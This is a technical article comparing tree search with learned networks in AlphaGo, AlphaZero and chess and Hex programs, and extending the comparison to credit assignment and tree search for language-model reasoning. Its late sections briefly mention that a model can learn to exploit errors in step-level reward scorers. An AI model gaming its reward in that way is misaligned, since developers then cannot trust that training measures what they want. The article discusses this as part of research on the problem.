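| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |

A second GPU added 557 points, two more added 112, and another four added 40. With only one GPU, the networks probably fell so far behind the search threads that the program searched most of the tree without their output. The one-GPU version's rating of 2,181 is close to the ratings of the versions with one component missing.

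Adding search threads on the single machine also brought shrinking gains, with 190 points from going from one thread to two and 89 from going from 16 to 32. Spreading the search over many machines added little at first, since the 64-GPU version won only about 52% of its games against the single machine. The version that played Fan Hui had 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs as the single machine, and it won 77% of its games against that machine.

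That advantage may still have mattered in October 2015. The single machine's rating of 2,890 was close to Fan Hui's 2,908, so on these ratings a match between them would have been about even. The large version was rated 232 points above him.

The full program is rated 2,890 at both two and five seconds per move. DeepMind probably used its rating from the first tournament to set the scale for the second, so the equal ratings don't show that the extra three seconds added no strength.

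### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

The AlphaGo Zero paper has the cleanest comparison, because it rates the same network with and without search. After 40 days of training, Silver and colleagues rated the full program, with five seconds per move, and the raw network, which runs once on the current position and plays the move with the highest probability.

| Player | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
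| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | one network run per move | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. At that gap, the raw network would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. That rate is too low to measure directly, so the ratings have to come from games against players of intermediate strength. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds would allow around 20,000 at the same speed.

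The raw network was about as strong as a professional, and only the version with search was superhuman. Ke Jie, the best human player, was rated about 3,700, according to a World Economic Forum (2017) article from the week of the paper's release. If his rating and the network's are on comparable scales, which is only roughly true, the raw network would have won about one game in 40 against him.

The raw network was also only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan. In two years, DeepMind had improved its network so much that running it once per move nearly matched the 2015 program, which used search, rollouts and 176 GPUs. The contributions of search and the networks are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because AlphaGo Zero's network had learned from the results of its own searches. Its rating of 3,055 involved no search during play but still depended on search during training.

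DeepMind also varied the network and kept the search the same. It trained four networks on one fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games and gave each of them AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional design with a residual network raised the rating by more than 600 points. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so much deeper networks remain trainable. Putting policy and value into one network with two outputs added about 600 more points, partly because the search then needed one network run per position instead of two. Silver and colleagues think it mattered more that learning both tasks at once forces the network to find features useful for both. The single network was slightly worse than separate networks at predicting moves, but better at predicting winners.

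Better networks therefore added about 1,200 points at a fixed thinking time, more than half of what search added to the finished network.

### How much training replaces how much search

A developer can make a program stronger by training it longer or by letting it search longer when it plays. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex suits this measurement because the board can be any size, and because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, which provides a fixed reference for the ratings.

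Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks, from a single neuron up to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other. Between random play and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points on every board size, so a program with twice the training computation of its opponent won about two games in three. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

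All these programs searched 64 positions per move, in training and in the rating games. Jones then took programs for the 9 × 9 board and varied how many positions they searched in play, from one to 512. Ten times more training computation made up for about 15 times less playing computation. This held even when the program searched a single position, which means it just follows its network.

For example, suppose a program cost one million units of computation to train and spends 450 units on each move. Three programs would then play equally well:

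| Training | Each move | Moves before the extra training pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 450 | |
| 10 million | 30 | about 21,000 |
| 100 million | 2 | about 3.2 million |

The second program takes nine million more units to train than the first but uses 420 fewer per move, so its total is lower after about 21,000 moves. The third takes another 90 million to train and saves only 28 more per move. For a single match, adding search is far more efficient than adding training, but much more training can be justified for a program that millions of people use every day.

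Jones had expected playing to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all of them. The exchange rate compares multiples, though. In absolute terms, the nine million extra units of training in the example add the same strength as 420 extra units on each move.

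These results come from one simple game with small networks, and Go may behave differently. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found a similar pattern in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago. It also examined which network size gives the best play for a given amount of training computation. The networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far smaller than the best size on its curve. If the curve holds for Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs with the same computation by using networks up to 100 times larger. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that developers can use such laws to work out the best network size before training.

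Neumann and Gros also mention that a larger network takes longer per position, which is a good reason to keep networks small when the program has a time limit for each move. DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero's network for use inside a search. A network designed to play alone would have been larger and presumably stronger, so the raw network, rated 2,130 points below the full program, was probably not the best that DeepMind could have done without search in 2017.

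### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used chess to test how much of a search a network can absorb if its developers set out to do that. Their paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first appeared as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" took ten million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, evaluate every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move and estimated the chance of winning after it. This gave 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years. The paper then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. The resulting program runs the network on each legal move and plays the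 one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

For comparison, they used AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. They ran each with its policy network alone, with its value network alone, and with a search of 400 simulations. The puzzles are positions in which the program must find a whole sequence of correct moves.

| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
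|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer solved almost as many puzzles without search as AlphaZero did with it. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But the transformer's rating was 412 points below that of the Stockfish setting that had labeled its data, so it would score about 9% against that setting. Increasing the model from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised its rating by 234 points, and doubling the size from there added 40. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether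 more scale would close the rest of the gap.

The transformer's "grandmaster level" refers to a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. Against bots there, it was rated 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings aren't comparable, that bots punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that humans resign lost games while bots play on. This last difference matters because the transformer often failed to finish won games. It evaluates each position separately, so when many moves all looked certain to win, it could wander between plans. The researchers fixed this by having the program play Stockfish's move whenever the top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The program therefore used a search engine's move in some positions, but only to finish games it was already winning.

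"Without search" is also only loosely true of the rows with a value network alone, because those programs try every legal move and evaluate the resulting position, which amounts to looking one move ahead. They were stronger than the corresponding policy networks by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, but needed about 30 network runs per move instead of one.

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's, much less than the 2,130 it added in Go. These figures don't show that search matters less in chess, because the chess programs ran 400 simulations while AlphaGo Zero ran perhaps 20,000. The two tables also rate different sets of players, and draws, which are common in chess, tend to keep ratings closer together.

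The experiment shows that a network can do much of what a chess engine does by searching, provided it is trained on the engine's output. Producing that training data took 24 years of Stockfish computing time, so the search took place before the games instead of during them.

### Look-ahead inside a network

Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo, told Dwarkesh that it had always been mysterious how a ten-layer network could stand in for such a deep simulation of the game. The network might recognize patterns that usually go with a good move, or it might calculate the next few moves in its layers. A former member of the Leela project recalls in the essay *AI Search* that by 2018 the team's larger networks seemed to look several moves ahead without any search. That impression came from watching games, and recognizing patterns well enough could produce the same play.

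Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the internal workings of a Leela policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network is a transformer that handles each of the 64 squares as a separate item, much as a language model handles tokens, so it is possible to test which square's internal numbers affect the chosen move. The researchers used puzzles with one clearly best line of play: a move, the opponent's reply, and a second move.

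In one test, they replaced the network's internal numbers for a single square with those it computes for a slightly altered position, and measured how much the probability of the correct first move changed. The effect was unusually large for the square where the second move would land, even though nothing had happened there yet. They also found parts of the network that pass information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. They then trained a small model, called a probe, to read the network's internal numbers, and it identified the second move with 92% accuracy.

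The first test is stronger evidence than the probe, because a probe can find information that the network computes but doesn't use. If changing the numbers changes the move, the network relies on them. The finding is narrow, since Jenner and colleagues chose positions where a forced line exists and the network finds it. A tree search also does much more than follow one line for three moves, since it compares many lines and drops the bad ones. In 2025, Diogo Cruz extended the analysis of the same network and reported signs of information about moves up to seven steps ahead and of more than one line being considered, but the results differed greatly between positions.

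If a network's layers perform part of a search, the number of layers should limit how far ahead it can look. The ablations by Ruoss and colleagues fit this only partly. Among transformers with the same number of parameters, one with 8 layers solved 79.5% of puzzles, one with 16 solved 81.3%, and one with 32 solved 79.5%.

### Search, learned evaluation or computation

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier helped create the first poker programs to beat top professionals, gives most of the credit to search during play. In 2023 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search and estimated that the search was worth about 100,000 times more training. Jones's measurements allow two rough checks. If every tenfold increase in training adds 500 points, making up the 2,130-point gap takes about 18,000 times more training. If ten times more training can replace 15 times more search,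 replacing a search of 20,000 simulations takes about 4,500 times more training. Both figures extrapolate from Hex far beyond the range Jones tested, so it isn't surprising that they differ. Even the lowest figure would have meant about 500 years of training on the machines that trained AlphaGo Zero in 40 days.

So Brown is right that DeepMind couldn't have reached 5,185 in 2017 without search. The estimate is weaker evidence of what search can do by itself. In the 2016 tournament, search without neural networks reached 1,457 points, below the policy network alone. Extra search also brought diminishing gains on the hardware of that time. Search made a good network much stronger, and Brown's argument applies to other fields only where something as good as AlphaGo Zero's network can guide the search and judge its results.

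Another view gives the networks more of the credit. In the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues stress that they had developed effective move selection and position evaluation for Go "for the first time". The ratings support this view, although the policy network made a bigger difference in 2016 than the value network, even though position evaluation was what Go programs had lacked for decades. AlphaGo still rated 487 points above Crazy Stone without its value network, but only 148 points above it without its policy network. By 2017, learned evaluation had replaced rollouts, and the improved network without search was almost as strong as the full AlphaGo Fan system.

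The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton makes a more general argument in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that can use more and more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton names search and learning as the two most important ways to use massive computation and cites Go as an example of both, though people sometimes cite the essay in favor of search and sometimes in favor of training.

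The computation AlphaGo used during a game doesn't explain its progress, since AlphaGo Zero played with a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee and was 1,446 Elo points stronger. The computation used in training fits much better. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run produced 29 million games. Assuming about 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, its network evaluated roughly nine trillion positions. By a similar count, the networks of the 2015 version processed something like 15 billion positions in training, hundreds of times fewer. Most of AlphaGo Zero's training computation was itself search, so Sutton's two methods, search and learning, were part of the same process.

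AlphaGo's results also support Sutton's claim about human knowledge. AlphaGo Master used almost the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and hand-made input features, and it ended up 327 points weaker. The comparison is imperfect because the two programs may have trained for different lengths of time.

Some of the strength came from better design rather than more computation. The residual design and the combined network added some 1,200 points with the same training games and thinking time. KataGo, released by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, later cut the computation needed to train a strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40, according to Jang. Jang adds that the work once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars, and now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computers.

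## Search as a teacher

AlphaGo Zero's raw network reached roughly professional strength because DeepMind trained it on the program's own searches. The program ran a search at every position of every training game, and training pushed the network towards what the search had found. The improved network made the next searches stronger, so the network then had better searches to learn from. The policy networks in the 2015 version had learned only from human moves and from wins and losses.

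### The training loop

The network starts with random weights. For any position it outputs *p*, a probability for each move, and *v*, an estimate of the result between −1 and +1. The training repeats four steps:

1. From the current position, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations. It uses *p* for the priors and *v* for the evaluations.
2. It converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π (pi), chooses a move from them and searches again from the next position.
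3. The game ends when both players pass, when one resigns, or after 722 moves. The result *z* is +1 in positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 in the others.
4. The training program draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. It adjusts the weights to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.

These steps run in parallel on different machines. After every 1,000 batches, the updated network plays 400 games against the best network so far, and it takes over generating the training games only if it wins more than 55% of those matches.

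Resigning saves computation, but a program that always resigns gets no data on how those games would have ended. DeepMind therefore played 10% of the games to the end and used them to keep winnable games below 5% of those resigned. In the Dwarkesh interview, Jang gives another reason to play games out. A network that stops training on late positions can forget how to evaluate them, and a search built on bad evaluations can recommend worse moves than the policy network alone. Jang calls the idea that search improves on the network "a heuristic", not a guarantee.

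### The loss function

A loss function is a number that measures how wrong the network is, and training changes the weights to make it smaller. Silver and colleagues used this one for AlphaGo Zero:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the error of the evaluation. If the network outputs +0.4 and the player to move goes on to win, this term is 0.36. If that player loses, it is 1.96.
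- −Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over all moves *a*, is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's. It is smallest when the two are identical.
- c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by *c* = 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which helps to prevent the network from memorizing its training games.

The three-move example shows what the middle term does. The network gave the favorite 60%, the alternative 30% and the long shot 10%, and 100 simulations gave them 27, 17 and 56 visits. The cross-entropy is 1.63, and it would fall to 0.98 if the network matched the search exactly. The update changes each move's score in proportion to π − p, so the favorite's score falls by 0.33 units, the alternative's falls by 0.13, and the long shot's rises by 0.46. AlphaGo's imitation training was a special case of this rule, with π equal to 1 for the human's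 move and 0 for all others.

If the network learns these new probabilities perfectly and the evaluations stay the same, the next search of 100 simulations starts from priors of 27%, 17% and 56% and gives the long shot about 84 visits. After another round of training, the long shot gets about 96. Each search starts from the probabilities the last one produced, so the network gradually learns what earlier searches had to work out.

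The game's result is essential to training, because if the network trained only on its own searches, nothing would tie its evaluations to who actually wins. Early in training the evaluations are nearly worthless, and the network mostly learns which finished or almost finished positions are wins. That knowledge then spreads to earlier positions, because the search looks ahead from them to later ones. Jang recommends teaching a program to evaluate endings before spending much computation on search, and found that 50,000 games of random play on a 9 × 9 board are enough for a fairly good start.

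### Three days of training

DeepMind's first training run of AlphaGo Zero lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the match conditions used in Seoul. A later 40-day run used a network twice as deep.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. At this level, then, how well a network predicted human moves was a poor measure of its strength. The self-taught network also came to understand ladders only late in training, though they are among the first things human beginners learn.

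### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, arrived at the same idea independently and called it expert iteration. A network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate a slow, strong tree search, the "expert", and then guides the expert's next searches. They published a version with only a policy network after DeepMind submitted its paper but before that paper appeared.

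They worked on 9 × 9 Hex with about 100,000 times less training computation than AlphaGo Zero, which made it practical to run comparisons that DeepMind didn't report. In one, they trained two networks on the same 100,000 searches. One learned to predict the move that the search chose, and the other learned the full distribution of visits. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second network was 50 Elo points stronger, give or take 13. A full distribution shows when two moves are nearly equal, so the network isn't penalized much for confusing them, and can concentrate on positions where the choice matters. (AlphaGo Zero's paper leaves open whether its targets after move 30 were still full distributions or only the most-visited move.)

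In another experiment, Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, the method that trained AlphaGo's self-play policy. Both started from the same network, and training was measured by the number of network evaluations, including those made during search. Expert iteration learned faster, ended up stronger and varied less from run to run. Anthony and colleagues think this is partly because a tree search considers many replies to each move, which keeps the network from adapting to a single opponent. This is the most direct evidence here that a network learns better from search than from wins and losses, though it comes from one small game.

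AlphaZero kept the loss function but allowed for draws, and it updated a single network continuously without testing each new version against the best so far. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which, unlike AlphaZero, did not need the rules to search because it learned to predict the rewards, good moves and evaluations that would follow from each choice.

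Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested search as a teacher in the video game Ms. Pacman. They trained MuZero's network by Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from the rewards that follow, without a search. The network learned much more slowly than MuZero and stopped improving at a far lower score. MuZero learned to play well even with six simulations per move, fewer than the number of possible actions.

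A program can also rerun its search on positions from old games. One version of MuZero did this with its latest network and trained on the updated targets. With the same limited amount of game experience, its median score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best earlier method. Jang tried something similar in Go and found that it works if the current program might still reach the old positions. Otherwise the network uses its capacity on situations that never come up.

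### One reward for a whole answer

Jang thinks language model training lacks this kind of teacher. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, which produced only 4.9 million results to learn from. The searches produced a target for every move, or roughly a billion targets, assuming about 200 moves per game. Even a move from a lost game got a useful target, because the search showed what the program should have played there.

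A language model in reinforcement learning usually gets one reward per answer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program marks each one right or wrong. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before a rescaling step. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer according to that answer's score. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that GRPO and REINFORCE both give the same signal to every token in an answer.

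*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a 2025 mathematics competition average about 23,000 tokens. Totals of 100,000 to 500,000 tokens are routine for agents, models that use tools over many turns. If an answer of 23,000 tokens goes wrong at token 20,000, the training also makes the 19,999 tokens before the mistake less likely.

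To see how the noise grows, suppose an answer consists of *T* choices between two options, and the model picks each option half the time. Only one choice affects whether the answer is right. Option A there leads to a right answer 60% of the time, and option B 40%. The reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

At the choice that matters, the REINFORCE rule changes A's score by +0.5 or −0.5, and the average change is +0.1. This is the signal. At each of the other choices the change is also ±0.5, but its average is 0. All the choices pass through the same weights, so in the worst case their changes all land on the same weight. The variances add up to 0.25 × T, and the typical size of the noise is 0.5 × √T. Averaging over *n* answers divides this by √n, so the noise shrinks to the size of the signal when *n* is about 25 × T:

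| Choices in the answer | Noise in one answer, relative to the signal | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 25 |
| 100 | 50 times | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 160 times | 25,000 |
| 23,000 | 760 times | 575,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,600 times | 2.5 million |

With a single reward of fixed size, as here, the variance grows in proportion to the length. Jang says it grows with the square of the length, which is true if every step has its own noisy reward, because the total reward then also gets noisier with length.

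In this example, an accurate search would find both options equally good at each irrelevant choice and return 50% for each. The model already assigns those probabilities, so those choices wouldn't change its weights. At the choice that matters, the search would favor A every time. Jang describes a similar case, in which two equal players play 100 games of 300 moves and one of them makes a single better move. The ideal update would ignore the other 29,999 moves, but a win-or-loss signal can't identify them.

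Dwarkesh Patel, the host, makes a related argument about information. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each one an equal chance of following "The sky is". Telling it that the answer is "blue" provides almost 17 bits of information. Telling it whether a random guess was right provides about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is nearly always wrong. A right-or-wrong verdict provides at most one bit, however long the answer is, and it provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time.

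AlphaGo Zero avoided only part of the credit assignment problem, because its value network still had to learn which positions were good from one result per game. But it learned this as a prediction problem, where errors average out over millions of similar positions, and the search then used the predictions to judge individual moves. Jang's comparison therefore depends on a value estimate that works partway through, which is much harder to get for half an answer than for half a game of Go.

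### Attempts to supply the missing targets

The most direct way to copy AlphaGo Zero is to have a language model search for good answers and then train on them. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes work that repeats this process. One of the best-known examples is rStar-Math, which Microsoft researchers published in January 2025. Over four rounds, a small model with 7 billion parameters generated solutions by tree search and trained on the good ones. Its score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, rose from 58.8% to 90.0%. But the model also used tree search while answering to reach 90.0%, so that score doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

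DeepSeek had less success. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's report on R1 describes difficulties in using this kind of search to improve a model repeatedly. The paper adds that methods that train on search trees often bring only modest gains over GRPO.

Other methods use trees to assign credit to individual steps. *TreeRL* (2025) has the model branch at various points in its answer and compares each step with the one before it. If half of the answers that pass through one step end up right, and three quarters of those that pass through the next do, the next step gets credit for the improvement. The rewards come from the finished answers, so there is no separate reward model for the language model to exploit. A method covered in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* avoids the extra branching. It groups ordinary GRPO answers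 into a tree by their shared beginnings and corrects the credit where they diverge. This takes little extra compute, but long answers probably diverge early, leaving few shared points to learn from.

Zhang's survey also lists methods that estimate the value of intermediate points by sampling, much like AlphaGo's rollouts. The model finishes a partial answer several times, and the share of right answers is the estimate. With eight continuations, the standard error is up to 0.18, and the difference between two estimates has an error of about 0.25. This is too imprecise to reliably detect a step that changes the chance of success by ten percentage points. Yet even eight continuations at each of 20 evenly spaced points in an answer add up to around 80 times the length of the original answer. AlphaGo's fast policy could finish a game in a millisecond, but language models have no comparably fast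 way to finish an answer.

Guessing which steps matter takes less computation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how improbable the model's own tokens were at each step of an agent's run. A step that was twice as surprising as the run's average gets a criticality score of 2, and the score determines how the method mixes two ways of assigning credit. The method needs no extra answers, but surprise is an imperfect measure of importance because a model can assign high probability to a disastrous mistake.

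### Counting ideas instead of wordings

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that tree search helps language models less than it could because it miscounts visits. A model can express one idea in many ways, and the search treats each wording as a new branch that it has hardly explored, whereas in Go it counts repeated visits to a move together. Jang similarly objects to using AlphaGo's selection formula for language models because they will almost never produce the same continuation twice, so the visit counts carry little information.

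In one of their examples, the search has explored branch A eight times and branches B and C once each. B uses the same substitution as A in different words, while C takes a new approach, but the search gives B and C the same bonus because they have the same number of visits. The researchers prove, for a simplified problem, that if every bad idea comes in *m* equivalent wordings, the search eventually loses *m* times as much reward exploring them as it would if each had only one wording.

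Their solution replaces visit counts with an estimate of how familiar an idea is. Each time the program reaches an internal state of the language model, it generates a new list of random +1s and −1s and trains a small extra layer to predict the list from the state. After one visit, the layer can reproduce the list exactly. After many visits with different lists, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. A small prediction therefore means the state is familiar. Because similar states get similar predictions, a visit to branch A also makes branch B look more familiar.

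In training, the program gives every token in a step the same credit, equal to the average result of the answers that include that step minus the average result for the whole question. So the search supplies a target for each step, but unlike in AlphaGo Zero, the distribution of visits isn't the target.

The researchers tested the method on two small models from the Qwen family. Using it in both training and answering raised the models' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.96 and 4.37 percentage points over ordinary tree search. When they kept the trained models fixed and changed only the search used for answering, the gains were 3.79 and 2.71 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from better search while answering, and better search during training added only about 1.2 and 1.7 points.

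### Self-play between language models

Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent at its own level and an unlimited supply of games. Antonoglou said in the Sequoia Capital interview that DeepMind did not need human experts because it already had the strongest Go player in the world to generate its data.

Researchers have begun to apply this to language models. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, one model invents short programming puzzles and then solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model earns rewards for puzzles that are neither trivial nor impossible. This training raised the average scores of 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics benchmarks by more than ten percentage points, although the puzzles were about code. In *SPIRAL* (2025), by Bo Liu and colleagues, a model played simple games against itself, such as tic-tac-toe and a three-card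 version of poker, and also got better at mathematics problems.

These projects use self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, but leave out the search. The model gets a single reward for a whole puzzle or game, which makes the method closer to AlphaGo's self-play policy of 2015. Self-play supplies new problems at the right level of difficulty, but it doesn't identify which of the model's tokens were good.

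### The case for one reward per answer

The strongest reply to Jang is that the simple method works. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a model, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct final answers and the right format, but none for individual reasoning steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter answers, and says outcome rewards produced the long chains of thought of R1 and OpenAI's o1. Patel says he is stunned by what models can learn from yes-or-no rewards.

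The calculation above makes the problem look worse than it is. Most tokens in a trained model's answer are more predictable than a coin flip. A token with a probability of 99% adds about 25 times less variance than one, so 23,000 such tokens add about as much noise as 900 coin flips, and the number of answers needed falls from 575,000 to about 23,000. The noise also cancels over many updates, so it slows learning but doesn't push it in a wrong direction. The same useful habit, such as checking a result, can also help in thousands of different problems, whereas the example has only one choice worth learning.

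How much a model learns from rewards also depends on where it starts. Patel's model that guesses "blue" once in 100,000 tries learns almost nothing from them, but developers start reinforcement learning with a model that has already learned from huge amounts of text and solves some of the problems. AlphaGo's self-play policy had the same advantage.

A reward for the final answer also measures what the developer wants, which most rewards for steps do not. Step rewards are estimates, and a model can learn to exploit their errors. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in detail, 32 were responses to the difficulty of checking intermediate steps. AlphaGo Zero's training targets were reliable because the rules determined the winner of every finished game and the search could look ahead from any position.

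Jang says that reward-only training can find a useful signal with millions of games. He considers it an open question whether forward search will return in some form for language models. Results so far suggest that he is right about how much a model can learn from each answer, but that developers have been able to compensate by training on more answers.

Telling which actions helped gets harder as tasks get longer. Zhang cites a setup in which software agents averaged 64 turns and about 131,000 tokens per task, so one wrong command on the third turn could cause dozens of sensible later ones to be penalized equally. Producing many such runs is expensive, and comparing alternatives within a run is harder than in Go. A Go program can return to any earlier position exactly and try another move. An agent may have sent an email or changed a database since that point, and a record of its text may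 omit something that affected the outcome. Zhang proves that in such cases the record can be too incomplete to show even whether an action helped or hurt.

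## Tree search over text, and what reasoning models do instead

AlphaGo ran a tree search at every move of a match. Since 2023, researchers have tried to give language models a similar search that runs while the model answers a question. Some of these attempts raised test scores a lot. But the reasoning models whose developers have published their methods answer by writing one long chain of thought, or several at once, without a tree search.

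### AlphaGo's parts in text

| In AlphaGo | In a search over text | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| position | the question and the answer so far | two wordings of the same idea count as different positions |
| legal move | the next token, or a whole reasoning step | nobody can list the possible steps or say exactly where one ends |
| prior | the probability the language model gives a continuation | it depends on wording and length as well as on the idea |
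| value network | a learned scorer, such as a process reward model | a wrong answer can get a high score |
| rollout | finishing the answer several times | it takes about as long as answering, and something has to mark the results |
| end of the game | a token that marks the end of the text | the model decides when to stop, and no rule names a winner |

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* divides these systems into a search mechanism, an estimate of how good a partial answer is, and transitions, meaning what each choice leads to. The transitions carry over best from Go, where the rules determine the position after a move. In text, the next position is the old text plus the new words.

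It is much less clear what a move should be. If every token is a move, most moves make no real difference to the answer, and no scorer can measure whether adding "the" improved it. Developers therefore usually search over whole steps, such as a line of calculation or a short paragraph. They have to decide for themselves where each step begins and ends. DeepSeek's researchers, for instance, prompted their model to mark its steps with tags.

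Longer steps make the prior harder to use. If a model gives each token of a step a probability of 90%, a step of 20 tokens has a probability of 12% and a step of 50 tokens has 0.5%. A search that put these numbers into AlphaGo's selection formula would favor short steps over long ones, even if both were equally good.

A Go position has at most 362 moves, and the policy network gives each one a probability in a single run. There are too many possible next sentences to list, so a tree search over text samples a few candidates from the language model and searches among those. The branches of the tree therefore depend on chance, which they did not in AlphaGo.

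Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, the Microsoft project that improved a small model over four rounds of tree search, use this selection score for each candidate step:

score = Q + c × √(ln N / n)

*Q* is the step's average result, *n* is its visit count, *N* is the visit count of the position before it, and *c* is a constant. The formula has no prior, so the model's preferences affect the search only through the sampling of candidate steps.

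Fixing the candidates also deals with Jang's objection that a language model almost never writes the same continuation twice, because the search can now return to a stored step and add to its visit count. But fixing them limits what the search can find. Suppose the step that leads to the solution has a 5% chance of being drawn each time, and the program draws eight candidates. There is a 66% chance that the step is not among them, in which case the search will never try it, however many simulations it runs. AlphaGo could take a long time to try a move with a tiny prior, but the move's bonus kept growing until it did.

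### Scorers and how they fail

Dean describes Go as a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end. A finished game has a winner, so DeepMind could label 30 million positions for its value network without human judgment. For text, the nearest equivalent is a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer, but its developers need to find a source of labels for those steps.

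One source is people, who labeled 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. A language model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and a scorer trained on the labels picked the one with the best-scoring steps. This solved about 78% of the problems, compared with about 72% when the scorer had learned only from final answers.

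Human labels are expensive, so Guan and colleagues used the search itself to label the steps. In the first two rounds, their program finished each answer and compared it with the known solution. It then added 1 to the total of every step on the path if the answer was right and subtracted 1 if it was wrong. Steps that often led to right answers ended up with high averages, much as moves did in AlphaGo's rollouts. The averages were too noisy to use as exact scores, so they took the two best and two worst candidates at each point and trained the scorer only to rank the good ones above the bad ones. From the third round on, this scorer guided the search.

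The correct answers were available because these were training problems. When a user asks a new question, the correct answer isn't available, so the search depends entirely on the scorer.

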